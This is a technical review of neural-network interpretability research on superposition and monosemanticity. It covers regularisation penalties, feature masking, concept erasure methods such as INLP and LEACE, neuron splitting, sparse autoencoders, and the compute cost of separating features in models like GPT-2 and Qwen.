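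The monosemanticity score is 1 if a neuron responds to only one class of images and 0 if it responds equally to all. The average was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with the strongest penalty, a difference within the noise. Accuracy fell from 61.2 to 59.6 per cent.

Other measurements did change. For each class, Ranka and colleagues took the 16 units that responded most strongly and copied their activations into the network while it processed an image from another class. This changed the output 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random units without the penalty, and 2.79 times as much with the strongest penalty. A sparse autoencoder also needed 11 per cent fewer active latents to represent the activations, but much of this reduction may be due to the lower accuracy.

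A penalty on differences between neighbours makes units more alike but does not separate the features within one unit, so it is unsurprising that the neurons became no more selective. The score may also miss some changes, because a neuron that detects stripes, for example, would respond to many classes and appear polysemantic. Still, the experiment shows that regularisation can make a network easier to analyse by some measures while leaving its neurons just as polysemantic.

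### Regularising a trained language model

Fine-tuning experiments are closer to the flattening procedure, which starts from a trained network. In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the preferred one. They added a penalty that pushes the correlations between activation vectors towards zero, applying it to one block of the model at a time with a weight of 0.0001.

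The penalty reduced the correlations further than DPO alone, especially late in training. It also improved results on all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. On a test of avoiding toxic continuations, for example, the share of acceptable answers rose from 44 to 56 per cent for the base version of Llama 2, but only from 56 to 57 per cent for Llama 3. GPT-3.5 judged the answers. An L1 penalty on the activations did worse than the decorrelation penalty in eight of the nine cases.

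Yan and colleagues conclude that monosemanticity should be encouraged, but their measure doesn't establish that the neurons became more monosemantic. It is one minus the cosine similarity between the activation vectors for different inputs. Rotating all the activations can turn monosemantic neurons into polysemantic ones without changing these similarities. The improvement may also simply come from the penalty reducing overfitting, since DPO overfits small datasets and Yan and colleagues themselves partly explain the gains this way.

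Activations can also overlap because inputs share a word form. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* found that shared word forms produced more neuron overlap than shared meanings in all nine language models it examined. A penalty could therefore reduce the measured overlap by separating different uses of the same word, without separating unrelated concepts.

### Does monosemanticity harm performance?

Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion in *Learning Towards Emergence* and penalise monosemantic neurons. They observe that these neurons seem to become rarer as language models grow, and suspect that this decline is one reason larger models perform better. Some of the same researchers had earlier suppressed monosemantic neurons while fine-tuning models of up to 88 million parameters and reported better performance. The newer paper applies the idea to training from scratch.

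They scored a neuron's response to an input by its squared distance from the neuron's average activation, divided by the variance. They penalised the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest scores in two middle layers. They trained Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters for a tenth of the usual number of steps, and tested them on three sets of questions, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

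The penalised models did better than the ordinary ones in 17 of 18 comparisons. Averaged over the three sets, their accuracy was 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points higher. This is weak evidence, because on one of the sets, where most questions have four options, every model scored below 25 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Dropout, a standard method that switches off random neurons during training, also matched the penalty's average improvement at 410 million parameters without worked examples.

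The score is also only loosely related to monosemanticity. Wang and colleagues showed that known monosemantic neurons score highly on inputs that contain their feature, but a neuron that responds strongly and rarely to each of three unrelated features would score highly too. The penalty suppresses unusually strong activations whatever their cause, so it may help for reasons unrelated to the number of features per neuron.

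The two groups also disagree about the effect of model size. Wang and colleagues found that monosemanticity, measured by their score, declined steadily as Pythia models grew from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues used a different indicator, based on each neuron's input weights and bias, and saw no consistent trend. The two largest GPT-2 models appeared more monosemantic than a smaller one, while the still larger GPT-Neo appeared less so. Even a clear trend would not show that monosemanticity limits a model's performance, since larger models differ from smaller ones in many other ways.

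Neither group measured capacity or counted the features in its neurons, so their results don't directly contradict each other, and neither shows how much separating features would hurt performance. In toy models, the effect depends on whether there are enough dimensions or neurons for the features. In the quadratic model, with more features than dimensions and diminishing returns, separating the features always raises the loss, because the loss is lowest when they share dimensions. With more neurons than features, Jermyn and colleagues found that monosemantic networks did at least as well as polysemantic ones.

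In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained toy autoencoders on 100 features with 20 dimensions in total, either in a single network or divided among 4, 10 or 20 small networks called experts, of which only some process each input. The more experts there were, the fewer features shared each dimension. The single network had the most superposition and the lowest loss, by about 0.03 to 0.08 at any given sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that models of this kind could be more interpretable without performing worse, but in their own experiments, reducing superposition while keeping the total number of dimensions fixed still raised the loss above the single network's.

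## Masking a feature out, retraining and stopping

The commenter who proposed the masking procedure didn't say how to remove a feature from the network. Several operations would count as masking, and they affect the remaining features very differently.

### Ways to mask a feature

In the quadratic model, masking feature i means setting x_i to zero. If the feature is a weighted sum of pixels, we can subtract it from every image. Text has no comparable sum to subtract, so a researcher might leave out every document that contains the feature. This also removes whatever else those documents contain. Filtering out French text, for example, removes most mentions of small French towns.

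Inside the network, we can subtract the feature's contribution to a layer's activations, x_i w_i. This leaves the other features untouched but requires an estimate of x_i, for instance from a sparse autoencoder. Projection needs only the direction. It replaces the activation vector h with

h − ((w_i · h) / (w_i · w_i)) w_i

which removes everything that lies along w_i, including parts of other features that overlap with it.

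Another option is to replace the feature's value with its average or with its value from another input (resampling). The quadratic model's inputs have a mean of zero, so using the average has the same effect as using zero. Resampling raises the loss more because it adds a random quantity to the output. In the four-feature example, setting feature 4 to zero without retraining raises the loss from 2.60 to 2.81, while resampling raises it to 3.63.

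Pochinkov and colleagues found the same order when they ablated half of the attention neurons in the language model OPT 1.3B. Replacing activations with zeros or averages reduced next-token accuracy from 55 per cent to 42 per cent, and using resampled values reduced it to between 26 and 30 per cent. Using each neuron's most common value did the least damage, leaving accuracy at 45 per cent. They suggest that ablation does harm by removing information and by pushing activations outside their usual range. They did not retrain the models, which might have reduced the second kind of harm.

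Resampling x_i has an advantage over zeroing it once retraining starts. If x_i is always zero, the weights that read it receive no gradient and keep their old values (unless weight decay shrinks them), so the network uses the feature again when the mask is removed. A resampled feature is noise, so training shrinks its weights towards zero. We could also set these weights to zero directly, but later training on unmasked inputs can restore them.

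### Projection removes a dimension

Suppose the unit vectors of two features are at an angle θ to each other. Projecting out the first leaves the second with length sin θ, so the second loses a share cos²θ of its squared length. That share is zero at 90°, a quarter at 60°, half at 45° and three quarters at 30°. If the vectors point in opposite directions, projecting out the first also removes the second entirely.

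If these are the only two features, a later layer can usually scale the second one back up, because it is now the only feature in the remaining dimension. Scaling is not enough when features outnumber dimensions. For example, if three features are unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, projecting out the first leaves the other two pointing in opposite directions along a single line, and their capacities fall from 2/3 to 1/2. If we subtract only the first feature's own contribution, the other two stay in the plane with capacities of 0.8, and retraining can turn them to a right angle.

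Capacity measures this collateral damage exactly. Projecting out w_i takes (w_i · w_j)²/n_i from the squared length of feature j, where n_i is the squared length of w_i. By the definition of capacity, the losses of all other features add up to

n_i (1/C_i − 1)

The sum is zero for a feature with its own dimension and grows as the feature's capacity shrinks. If 400 features of equal length spread evenly over 30 dimensions, each has a capacity of 0.075. Projecting out one of them removes, on average, about 3 per cent of the squared length of each of the others, which adds up to the squared length of about 12 features.

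Projection is therefore the wrong operation for the masking loop. The loop should reduce the number of features until they fit the layer, but each projection also removes a dimension. A layer that starts with N features and D dimensions has at best N − 1 features and D − 1 dimensions after one round, so the surplus of features over dimensions is no smaller.

If we keep the projection in place and retrain the weights before it, any feature can move into the remaining dimensions, so the projection doesn't determine which feature the network loses. In the four-feature example, the new optimum is the same whichever direction we project out. Features 1, 2 and 3 share the remaining dimension, with capacities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and feature 4 has none. Feature 1 therefore has the largest share even if we projected out its original direction. The table compares the two operations, with retraining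 after each round.

| Stage | Dimensions left after deleting inputs | Loss after deleting inputs | Dimensions left after projecting | Loss after projecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2.60 | 2 | 2.60 |
| After round 1 | 2 | 2.77 | 1 | 6.19 |
| After round 2 | 2 | 4.16 | 0 | 17.28 |

### Iterative nullspace projection

The best-studied loop of this kind does use projection, because it has a different goal. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) wanted to remove one labelled concept, such as gender, from vectors that represent words or texts. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows.

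1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors.
2. Project all vectors onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of directions that it ignores.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat.
4. Stop after a set number of rounds, or when no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

Each classifier's direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so the projections combine into a single projection. For a binary concept, each round removes one dimension.

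Ravfogel and colleagues first applied INLP to GloVe word embeddings, using 7,500 words with a male bias, 7,500 with a female bias and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier could initially tell male-biased from female-biased words with 100 per cent accuracy, but after 35 rounds the accuracy was 49.3 per cent. Removing just ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4 per cent, while removing ten directions that people had chosen, such as the difference between "he" and "she", lowered it only to 80.7 per cent. Even a familiar concept can therefore be partly encoded in directions that people might not think to choose.

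A second experiment used about 393,000 short biographies to predict people's professions from the vectors of the language model BERT. INLP with 300 classifiers reduced the difference between men and women in how often the predictor recognised their profession, from 0.184 to 0.095. Accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent.

Removing a concept does more damage when the concept is correlated with the task. In an experiment on tweets, Ravfogel and colleagues removed information about the author's race from vectors used to predict sentiment. When race and sentiment were unrelated in the data, accuracy fell from 76 to 75 per cent. When 80 per cent of the positive tweets came from one group and 80 per cent of the negative tweets came from the other, accuracy fell from 84 to 67 per cent. Some of the original 84 per cent presumably came from using race as a clue to sentiment.

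### Erasing a concept in one step

INLP needs many rounds because the direction that best predicts a concept is generally not the direction along which the groups differ. Suppose two groups differ by 1 in the average activation of neuron 1 and not at all in that of neuron 2. Within each group, each neuron has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The best linear classifier uses the activation of neuron 1 minus half that of neuron 2, because the subtraction cancels some of the noise in neuron 1. Projecting out this direction leaves 45 per cent of the distance between the group averages. INLP then needs a second round, which removes the only remaining dimension.

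*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which has an exact formula. The paper proves that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if all classes of the concept have the same average vector. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible in mean squared distance. It rescales the data so that the variance is equal in every direction, projects out the directions correlated with the concept, and reverses the rescaling.

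In the two-neuron example, LEACE uses the same classifier as INLP but subtracts the result along the direction in which the groups differ. If we measure both activations from their averages, neuron 1's activation becomes half of neuron 2's, which doesn't change. The groups then have equal averages, and one dimension is left.

In the *LEACE* paper, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from BERT's activations, but classifiers could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE erased the concept by removing only 17 dimensions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the group averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It attributed INLP's additional effects to the loss of dimensions. A researcher who uses INLP to measure how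 much a network relies on a concept may therefore also be measuring damage to other features.

The same problem affects how much the loss rises when the masking loop removes a feature. In the *LEACE* paper, erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with the paper's own method, and to 3.24 with an older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between activations. Erasing random directions had almost no effect.

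### Information that survives

Giving two groups equal average activations stops only linear classifiers. If a neuron is always at 0 in one group and equally often at 1 and −1 in the other, the averages are equal, but the square of the activation still identifies the group. After INLP on the word embeddings, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85 per cent accuracy.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this for LEACE on face images, with four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes. The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with the attribute above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. On the data used to fit LEACE, linear classifiers scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new images, linear classifiers scored 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

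They also erased signs of a chest tube from the vectors of chest X-rays. Doctors use these tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so the tube and the diagnosis often occur together. A linear classifier's score for detecting collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, but a small neural network's score fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Most of the diagnostic information was still there in a form that linear classifiers couldn't use.

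Other methods target nonlinear information. *Shielded Representations* (2023) repeats the INLP loop with a neural network as the classifier and moves each vector to a point where that classifier can no longer distinguish the groups. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that keeping fewer dimensions makes a concept steadily harder to recover, so stronger erasure again removes more information about other features. The *LEACE* paper conjectures that nobody can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data was generated.

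### From labelled concepts to unlabelled features

INLP and LEACE need a label for the concept, and the masking loop has none. But once the search proposes a candidate feature, its strength on each input can serve as the label. The *LEACE* paper shows that its formula also works for continuous quantities if we judge predictions by squared error. LEACE could therefore remove the candidate from a layer in one step, which would help measure how much the network depends on that feature.

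LEACE still removes a dimension, though. At the optimum of the quadratic model, the activations of the shared features have equal variance in every direction, so LEACE's rescaling has no effect and it reduces to ordinary projection along w_i. *MidSteer* (2026) proves a similar equivalence between LEACE and a common way of steering models away from a concept. Even the least disruptive linear erasure would leave the layer as crowded as before, so the loop itself should delete the feature from the inputs or subtract only the feature's own contribution.

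### Retraining can bring the feature back

Whether a network can recover a masked feature depends on where the mask is and which weights we retrain. If the mask is on the inputs, the network can recover the feature only from other inputs that are correlated with it. In the earlier example with two identical copies of an input, retraining fully made up for the loss of one copy. An input that has a correlation of 0.9 with the masked one explains 81 per cent of the masked input's variance.

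If the mask is inside the network, the layers before it can learn to encode the information in another direction during retraining. Ravfogel and colleagues avoid this by freezing those layers and retraining only the final layer, but even that can undo part of the mask's effect. In the *LEACE* paper's version of the biography experiment, erasing gender reduced the difference in recognition rates from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the final classifier raised accuracy from 77.3 to 78.1 per cent, but it raised the difference to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the improvement.

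This is probably because LEACE equalises the averages over all biographies, but not within each profession. He and colleagues prove that if a task and a concept are correlated, no vectors can hide the concept from linear classifiers both overall and within each task label while keeping a linear signal for the task. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem and trained each INLP classifier on people from a single profession.

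Retraining the earlier layers gives the network more ways to preserve the feature despite the mask. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that when training penalises a concept's direction in a layer, the concept can disappear from that layer, move to another direction or persist in a nonlinear form.

Networks may also compensate for an ablation without retraining, because other components take over part of the lost function. This is known as self-repair or the hydra effect. Pochinkov and colleagues cite it as evidence that language models contain redundant circuits even when trained without dropout, which would encourage redundancy. A feature can then appear unimportant because other components compensate well for its loss.

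In the quadratic model, removing the mask after the loop and training further would undo the separation. Feature 2 has a marginal return of 1.28 at full capacity, while features 3 and 4 have marginal returns of 11.52 and 5.12 at zero capacity. If the inputs for features 3 and 4 are available again and their weights are not exactly zero, training gives capacity back to both until all four features share dimensions and the loss returns to 2.60.

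### Features move between rounds

Retraining also moves the remaining features, so a direction recorded in one round may be wrong in the next. In the quadratic model, this can happen even at the optimum, because rotating all the feature vectors together does not change the loss. The four features can also move relative to each other. By our calculation, the angle between features 1 and 2 can take any value from 71 to 90 degrees without changing the loss or any feature's capacity. Recording a feature as a combination of inputs is safer, since the inputs do not rotate. This does not help with features that the network first computes in later layers, because retraining can change how it computes them. Scores also go out of date, so both procedures search again after every round.

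The *LEACE* paper describes a similar problem that arises without retraining. Erasing a concept in one layer changes the activations in all later layers, so erasers fitted separately to the original network may fail when applied together. The paper instead fits and applies an eraser to the first layer, recomputes the activations, and repeats this for each subsequent layer.

Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, train a network to compress images or sound for transmission while hiding attributes such as gender. They argue that a network can learn to route information around a fixed projection, so they refit the LEACE projection every five passes through the training data.

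A neural network trained to guess gender from the result was right 54.8 per cent of the time on face images, less than the 58.0 per cent achievable from the task label alone. This is weak evidence for refitting, because the figure was only 2.1 points higher for a network with no privacy protection, and because the training also penalised information about gender in other ways. No run of the masking loop has been published, so it is unknown how far features would drift between rounds.

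### When to stop

In the original proposal, the loop stops when every remaining feature has a dimension to itself, so every capacity is 0 or 1. Measured capacities will rarely be exactly 0 or 1, so the rule needs a tolerance. A tolerance of 0.1 would accept features 1 and 2 before the final retraining, when their directions still overlap. The loop may also stop while the real features still share dimensions if the search misses features or returns mixtures of them.

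A limit on the loss is easier to apply, but it may stop the loop before any feature has been separated. If we allow the loss in the four-feature example to rise by 10 per cent, the loop stops after the first round, while the three remaining features still share dimensions. Separating any of them requires a rise of 60 per cent. An average loss can also barely reflect damage to rare features. If a feature occurs in one input in 10,000 and removing it raises the loss on that input by 5, the average rises by only 0.0005.

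We could instead stop when there are no more features than dimensions, but this requires a count of the features. The rule also fails when features share neurons by accident, because a layer with 100 features and 1,000 neurons already satisfies it even if some of its neurons are polysemantic. Fixing the number of rounds in advance is no better. On BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed far more dimensions than necessary and still did not remove all of the target information.

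INLP's other rule is to stop when no classifier can detect the concept. The same test is useful for checking that a masked feature is gone. It needs new data and a nonlinear classifier, because a linear classifier can score at chance on the fitting data while a neural network still detects the concept.

Features may separate only in the last round, so earlier results are a poor guide to whether to continue. It would be safer to save the network after every round, run the loop past the expected stopping point, and then choose a saved network based on its loss and how many features it separates.

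## Computational cost and the size of the model

The commenter supposed that handling one feature at a time would be too slow for anything but toy networks. The total compute for either procedure is the number of rounds multiplied by the compute per round, and each round consists of a search and some retraining. For a layer with N features and D dimensions, masking takes N − D rounds.

### One feature per round

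For GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, D is 768. Nobody knows N, but the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder can stand in for it. Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* lists 24,576 latents for one layer, or 32 per dimension. Masking would then take 23,808 rounds. If each round of retraining uses 1 per cent of the original training compute, we calculate that the loop uses as much compute as 238 full trainings. To keep the total below one full training, each round could use no more than about 0.004 per cent.

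If each round of flattening removes one feature, the process would take about 23,808 rounds. Earlier penalties have to stay in the loss, so the loss would end up with 23,808 extra terms.

The search can take more compute than the retraining. If each round ablates every remaining candidate, the loop needs about 302 million ablations. Even at a millionth of the training compute each, they add up to another 302 training runs. Retraining the network before scoring each candidate, at 1 per cent of the training compute each time, would take the equivalent of three million training runs. If gradient estimates pick 100 candidates per round and the loop ablates only those, the ablations take the equivalent of 2.4 training runs.

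Measuring capacities takes little computation by comparison, provided that the feature vectors are known. Computing every C_i directly from its definition requires the overlap of every feature with every other, or 604 million overlaps for 24,576 features. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) rewrite the formula in *Spectral Superposition* using the matrix F = WWᵀ, where the columns of W are the feature vectors. The sum of squared overlaps for feature i is then w_iᵀFw_i. F has only 768 × 768 entries, and by our count this method takes a sixteenth of the multiplications.

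The network would also lose ability, since only 768 of the 24,576 features, or 3.1 per cent, would survive. How much this harms the network depends on how unequal the features are in importance. We calculated the effect in the quadratic model for 24,576 features that are each active in 0.1 per cent of inputs. If all are equally important, the original network leaves 3.3 per cent of the target's variance unexplained and the separated network leaves 96.9 per cent. The top 768 features explain 68 per cent of the variance if the importance weights are instead proportional to one over the square root of a feature's rank, and 99.9 per cent if they are proportional to one over the rank. Even in the last case, the network can no longer use the other 23,808 features, although their absence barely changes the average loss.

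### Removing features in groups

The simplest way to use fewer rounds is to remove a fixed share of the remaining features in each round. The table shows our calculations for the GPT-2 example, with each round still taking 1 per cent of the training compute.

| Removed per round | Rounds | Cost in full trainings | Features removed in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 23,808 | 238 | 1 |
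| 1 per cent | 345 | 3.5 | 246 |
| 20 per cent | 16 | 0.16 | 4,915 |
| 50 per cent | 5 | 0.05 | 12,288 |
| All surplus features | 1 | 0.01 | 23,808 |

Larger groups probably need longer retraining, so the lower rows underestimate the compute required. But even if each round took 10 per cent of the original training compute, removing 20 per cent at a time would take only as much compute as 1.6 full trainings.

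When the loop removes features in groups, it can't re-score them within a group, so it might remove both copies of a duplicated input at once. The loop could catch such cases by measuring the joint effect of a group before removing it. Group removal may also lose less precision than it seems to, since Mishra found the ranking of single neurons to be almost pure noise.

The best evidence on group size comes from pruning research. One-shot pruning removes all the selected parameters in one step and then retrains the network, while iterative pruning alternates between removing some and retraining. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on image classifiers and a small language model. Retraining continued until the validation score stopped improving, so that an arbitrary retraining length would not put either method at a disadvantage.

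One-shot pruning generally did better than iterative pruning when removing less than about 80 per cent of a convolutional network's weights. Iterative pruning did better above that level, and also for transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. In a test with a ResNet image classifier, the 80 per cent boundary held when both methods had the same total number of retraining epochs. Removing a fixed share of the remaining weights usually worked better than removing a fixed number. The masking loop would remove 96.9 per cent of a transformer's features, so these results favour several rounds over one.

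Janusz and colleagues found that steps could be too small as well as too large. Their best schedule in most cases was a hybrid that makes 60 to 80 per cent of the intended cuts at once, retrains for a long time and then continues in small steps. In the GPT-2 example, this schedule might remove 16,666 features in the first round and 2 per cent of the remainder in each later round, for a total of 117 rounds.

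The scoring method also mattered less as pruning went further. When more than 90 per cent of the weights were removed, ranking them by size worked about as well as using first or second derivatives of the loss. If features behave similarly, the loop's search could also use less computation. But a weight is a much smaller unit than a feature, and a pruned network can perform well without having monosemantic neurons.

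The language model had 33 million parameters and wrote simple stories. One-shot pruning harmed it even when only 10 to 20 per cent of the parameters were removed, whereas its perplexity improved as iterative pruning progressed. Janusz and colleagues take this as a sign of redundant parameters, though the repeated fine-tuning alone may have improved the model. *Neural expressiveness for beyond importance model compression* (2025) likewise reports that an object detector's performance declined less and recovered better after each step when it was pruned iteratively.

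For larger language models, the layer-removal experiments by Su and colleagues also favour re-evaluating after each removal over scoring once.

### Replacing retraining with a formula

The loop could keep its small steps if each round took less compute. Optimal brain surgeon could replace retraining, because its formula also gives the best adjustment of the remaining weights. This adjustment is exact if the loss is quadratic in the weights.

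In the earlier example of predicting a + b from a, b and a noisy copy of their sum, the trained weights are 1, 1 and 0. After a is removed, the formula changes the weight of b to 0.09 and the weight of the noisy sum to 0.91, which is the best possible adjustment.

Janusz and colleagues note that the inverse of the Hessian takes considerable effort to compute. But for a linear readout of 24,576 features, the matrix has only 604 million entries, and a simple correction updates the inverse after each removal. By our estimate, all 23,808 rounds would take about 2 × 10¹³ multiplications. GPT-2 small, with its 124 million weights, needs roughly as many to process 160,000 tokens, so removing one feature per round would be practical.

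The formula is less accurate when the loss is not quadratic. We tested a second-order estimate on the four-feature example, using the curvature h_i and allowing the other features to take over the freed capacity:

½C_i² · [h_i + 1 / Σ_{j≠i}(1/h_j)]

| Feature removed | Second-order estimate | Actual removal cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 3.26 |
| 1 | 2.41 | 6.14 |

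The estimate ranks the features correctly but is a quarter too low for feature 4 and 61 per cent too low for feature 1. Errors could also accumulate over thousands of rounds, so a loop of this kind would need occasional retraining.

A more basic drawback of updating only the readout is that the feature vectors don't move. In the four-feature example, only retraining made features 1 and 2 perpendicular. A formula that updates only the readout can limit the damage from a removal, as the linear repair of Su and colleagues did, but it cannot finish separating the features.

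### One layer or one task at a time

The figure of 238 trainings covers one layer of GPT-2 small. Running the loop separately on each of the model's 12 layers would take 285,696 rounds, equivalent to 2,857 trainings. Treating only one layer avoids most of this computation but leaves the other layers polysemantic.

*Exploring Federated Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that researchers usually prune large language models layer by layer, and that a layer's pruning scores depend on the previous layer's output. Choosing the cuts for all layers in advance therefore gives different results from pruning one layer and recomputing the inputs to the next.

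Some features may also span several layers. Shi and colleagues report a comparison of two kinds of transcoder on an 18-layer model. Transcoders are sparse networks trained to imitate parts of a model's computation. With 10 million latents in total, separate transcoders for each layer accounted for 37 per cent of the weighted paths from input to output. A transcoder whose latents could write to several layers accounted for 61 per cent. The separate transcoders may do worse partly because their paths are longer, averaging 3.7 steps instead of 2.3, so each path has more chances to run into an error.

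Another option is to separate only the features that matter for one task. If a task used 1,000 of GPT-2's features, restricting the training data to that task would mask most of the others in one step. The loop would then take 232 rounds and keep 77 per cent of the task's features. If the task used 768 features or fewer, the layer would have room for all of them and would need no further masking.

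The network would lose its other abilities and become a model of one task. A neuron that is monosemantic on the task's data might still respond to unrelated features elsewhere, as many units did in Gao and colleagues' sparse circuits. Behaviour that seems narrow can also involve many features. Ivanov and colleagues cite a study in which 2,538 autoencoder features had to be ablated to make Gemma 2 2B refuse requests. In the same study, backup features became active when others were suppressed.

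### Splitting neurons instead of removing features

All these shortcuts reduce computation, but a layer of fixed width still keeps at most D separate features. Keeping more requires more units. Jermyn and colleagues trained wider toy networks from scratch, whereas two newer methods add units to a trained network without retraining it.

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, split channels, which are the convolutional counterpart of neurons. They assume that unrelated concepts reach a channel through different channels of the previous layer. One channel in their ResNet-50 classifier responded to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. To detect such channels, they measured how much each channel in the previous layer contributed to the response for images of each class, and compared the two patterns. They treated a channel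 as polysemantic if the cosine similarity between the patterns was below 0.5, and for clocks and cauliflowers it was 0.47.

They then replaced the channel with three new ones. Let A be the incoming weights that matter mainly for the first concept, B those that matter mainly for the second, and S the rest. The new channels have weights A + S, B + S and S. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives A + B + S, the original weights, so the network's output doesn't change.

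Hesse and colleagues tested this on all channels in the network's penultimate layer that met their criterion. For images of the first concept, the first new channel's activation was on average 114 per cent of the original channel's, and the second's was −9 per cent. For images of the second concept, the first new channel averaged −21 per cent and the second 125 per cent. The third channel stayed close to zero. The method requires class labels and splits only two concepts at a time, and the experiment covered one layer of one network.

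Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, removed the need for labels. Their method works on one neuron at a time.

1. Collect the image regions that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. For each region, multiply the activation of every unit in the previous layer by its weight to the neuron. This gives the exact contribution of each unit.
3. Group regions with similar patterns of contributions. The clustering algorithm chooses the number of groups.
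4. Create one subunit per group. Give each incoming weight to the groups for which it matters clearly more, or divide it equally among all groups if there is no clear difference.
5. Add up the subunits to recover the original neuron.

For example, suppose a neuron has incoming weights of 2, 2 and 1. Dogs activate the first and third inputs, and violins activate the second and third. The method creates a dog subunit with weights of 2, 0 and 0.5 and a violin subunit with weights of 0, 2 and 0.5. If each active input has a strength of 1, a dog produces 2.5 in the dog subunit and 0.5 in the violin subunit, which add up to the original activation of 3.

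The main test used the last layer of DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and aimed for about eight times as many units. In the table, coherence measures how similar a unit's most strongly activating images are. Concept prediction is the correlation, times 100, between a unit's activation and a prediction based on a single concept. The last two columns show how well the method preserves the original model.

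| Method | Coherence | Concept prediction | Classification accuracy (%) | Variance preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3 | 100 |
| Matching-pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3 | 100 |

Splitting the weights at random did much worse, so having more units does not fully explain the improvement. Bağcı and colleagues had three vision-language models judge pairs of units by the images that activated them most. DUNE's subunits won 67 per cent of their comparisons, against 43 per cent for the original neurons. Semi-NMF, a matrix factorisation method, won 78 per cent but preserved only 57 per cent of the variance. On one H100 graphics processor, the split model took 17 per cent longer than the original to process each batch of images and used 15 per cent more memory.

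A correlation of 0.34 with the best single concept is low, so many subunits are probably not fully monosemantic. Subunits of different neurons can also represent the same concept, because the method treats each neuron separately. The method currently works only on linear layers and the simplest convolutions. In a test of editing image captions, its best setting scored 38.9 on a scale where 100 would mean removing the target concept every time and keeping all the others. The autoencoders it was compared with scored lower.

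The additional units do not remove superposition from the original layer either. The network adds the subunits back together before passing the result on, so the next layer receives the same overlapping features as before. The subunits are linear functions of 3,072 inputs, so their activations span at most 3,072 dimensions and can fully separate at most 3,072 features, however many subunits the method creates. Splitting avoids the loss in ability by making the computation easier to read while leaving the representation unchanged, which is a weaker result than the masking loop is meant to achieve.

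### Sparse autoencoders on large models

Sparse autoencoders also leave the original network unchanged and learn all their latents in one training run. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides these autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen language models. The table shows how many rounds masking would take if we treated each latent as one feature.

| Model | Dimensions of the layer | Latents | Rounds, one feature at a time | Rounds, 20 per cent at a time | Features that survive |
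|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 24,576 | 23,808 | 16 | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 61,440 | 13 | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 81,920 | 76,800 | 13 | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 131,072 | 129,024 | 19 | 1.6% |

The number of rounds grows with the number of features if each round removes only one. If each round instead removes a fixed share of the features, the number of rounds depends only on the ratio of features to dimensions, so a larger model may need fewer rounds than GPT-2 small. Each round would still take more compute, because retraining a larger model does.

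The number of rounds also depends on the chosen dictionary size. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. If each latent counts as one feature, that layer alone would need almost 34 million rounds. If each round takes 1 per cent of the computation of a full training, the total would equal about 340,000 full trainings.

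Training a single autoencoder takes far less compute. The model card *GPT2 Small SAEs* lists 300 million training tokens for each of the 12 GPT-2 dictionaries. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) describes autoencoders with 131,072 latents for language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, each trained on 500 million tokens with a single graphics processor. But Shi and colleagues report that training the more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models took over 20 per cent as much compute as training GPT-3, or an average of about 0.05 per cent per autoencoder.

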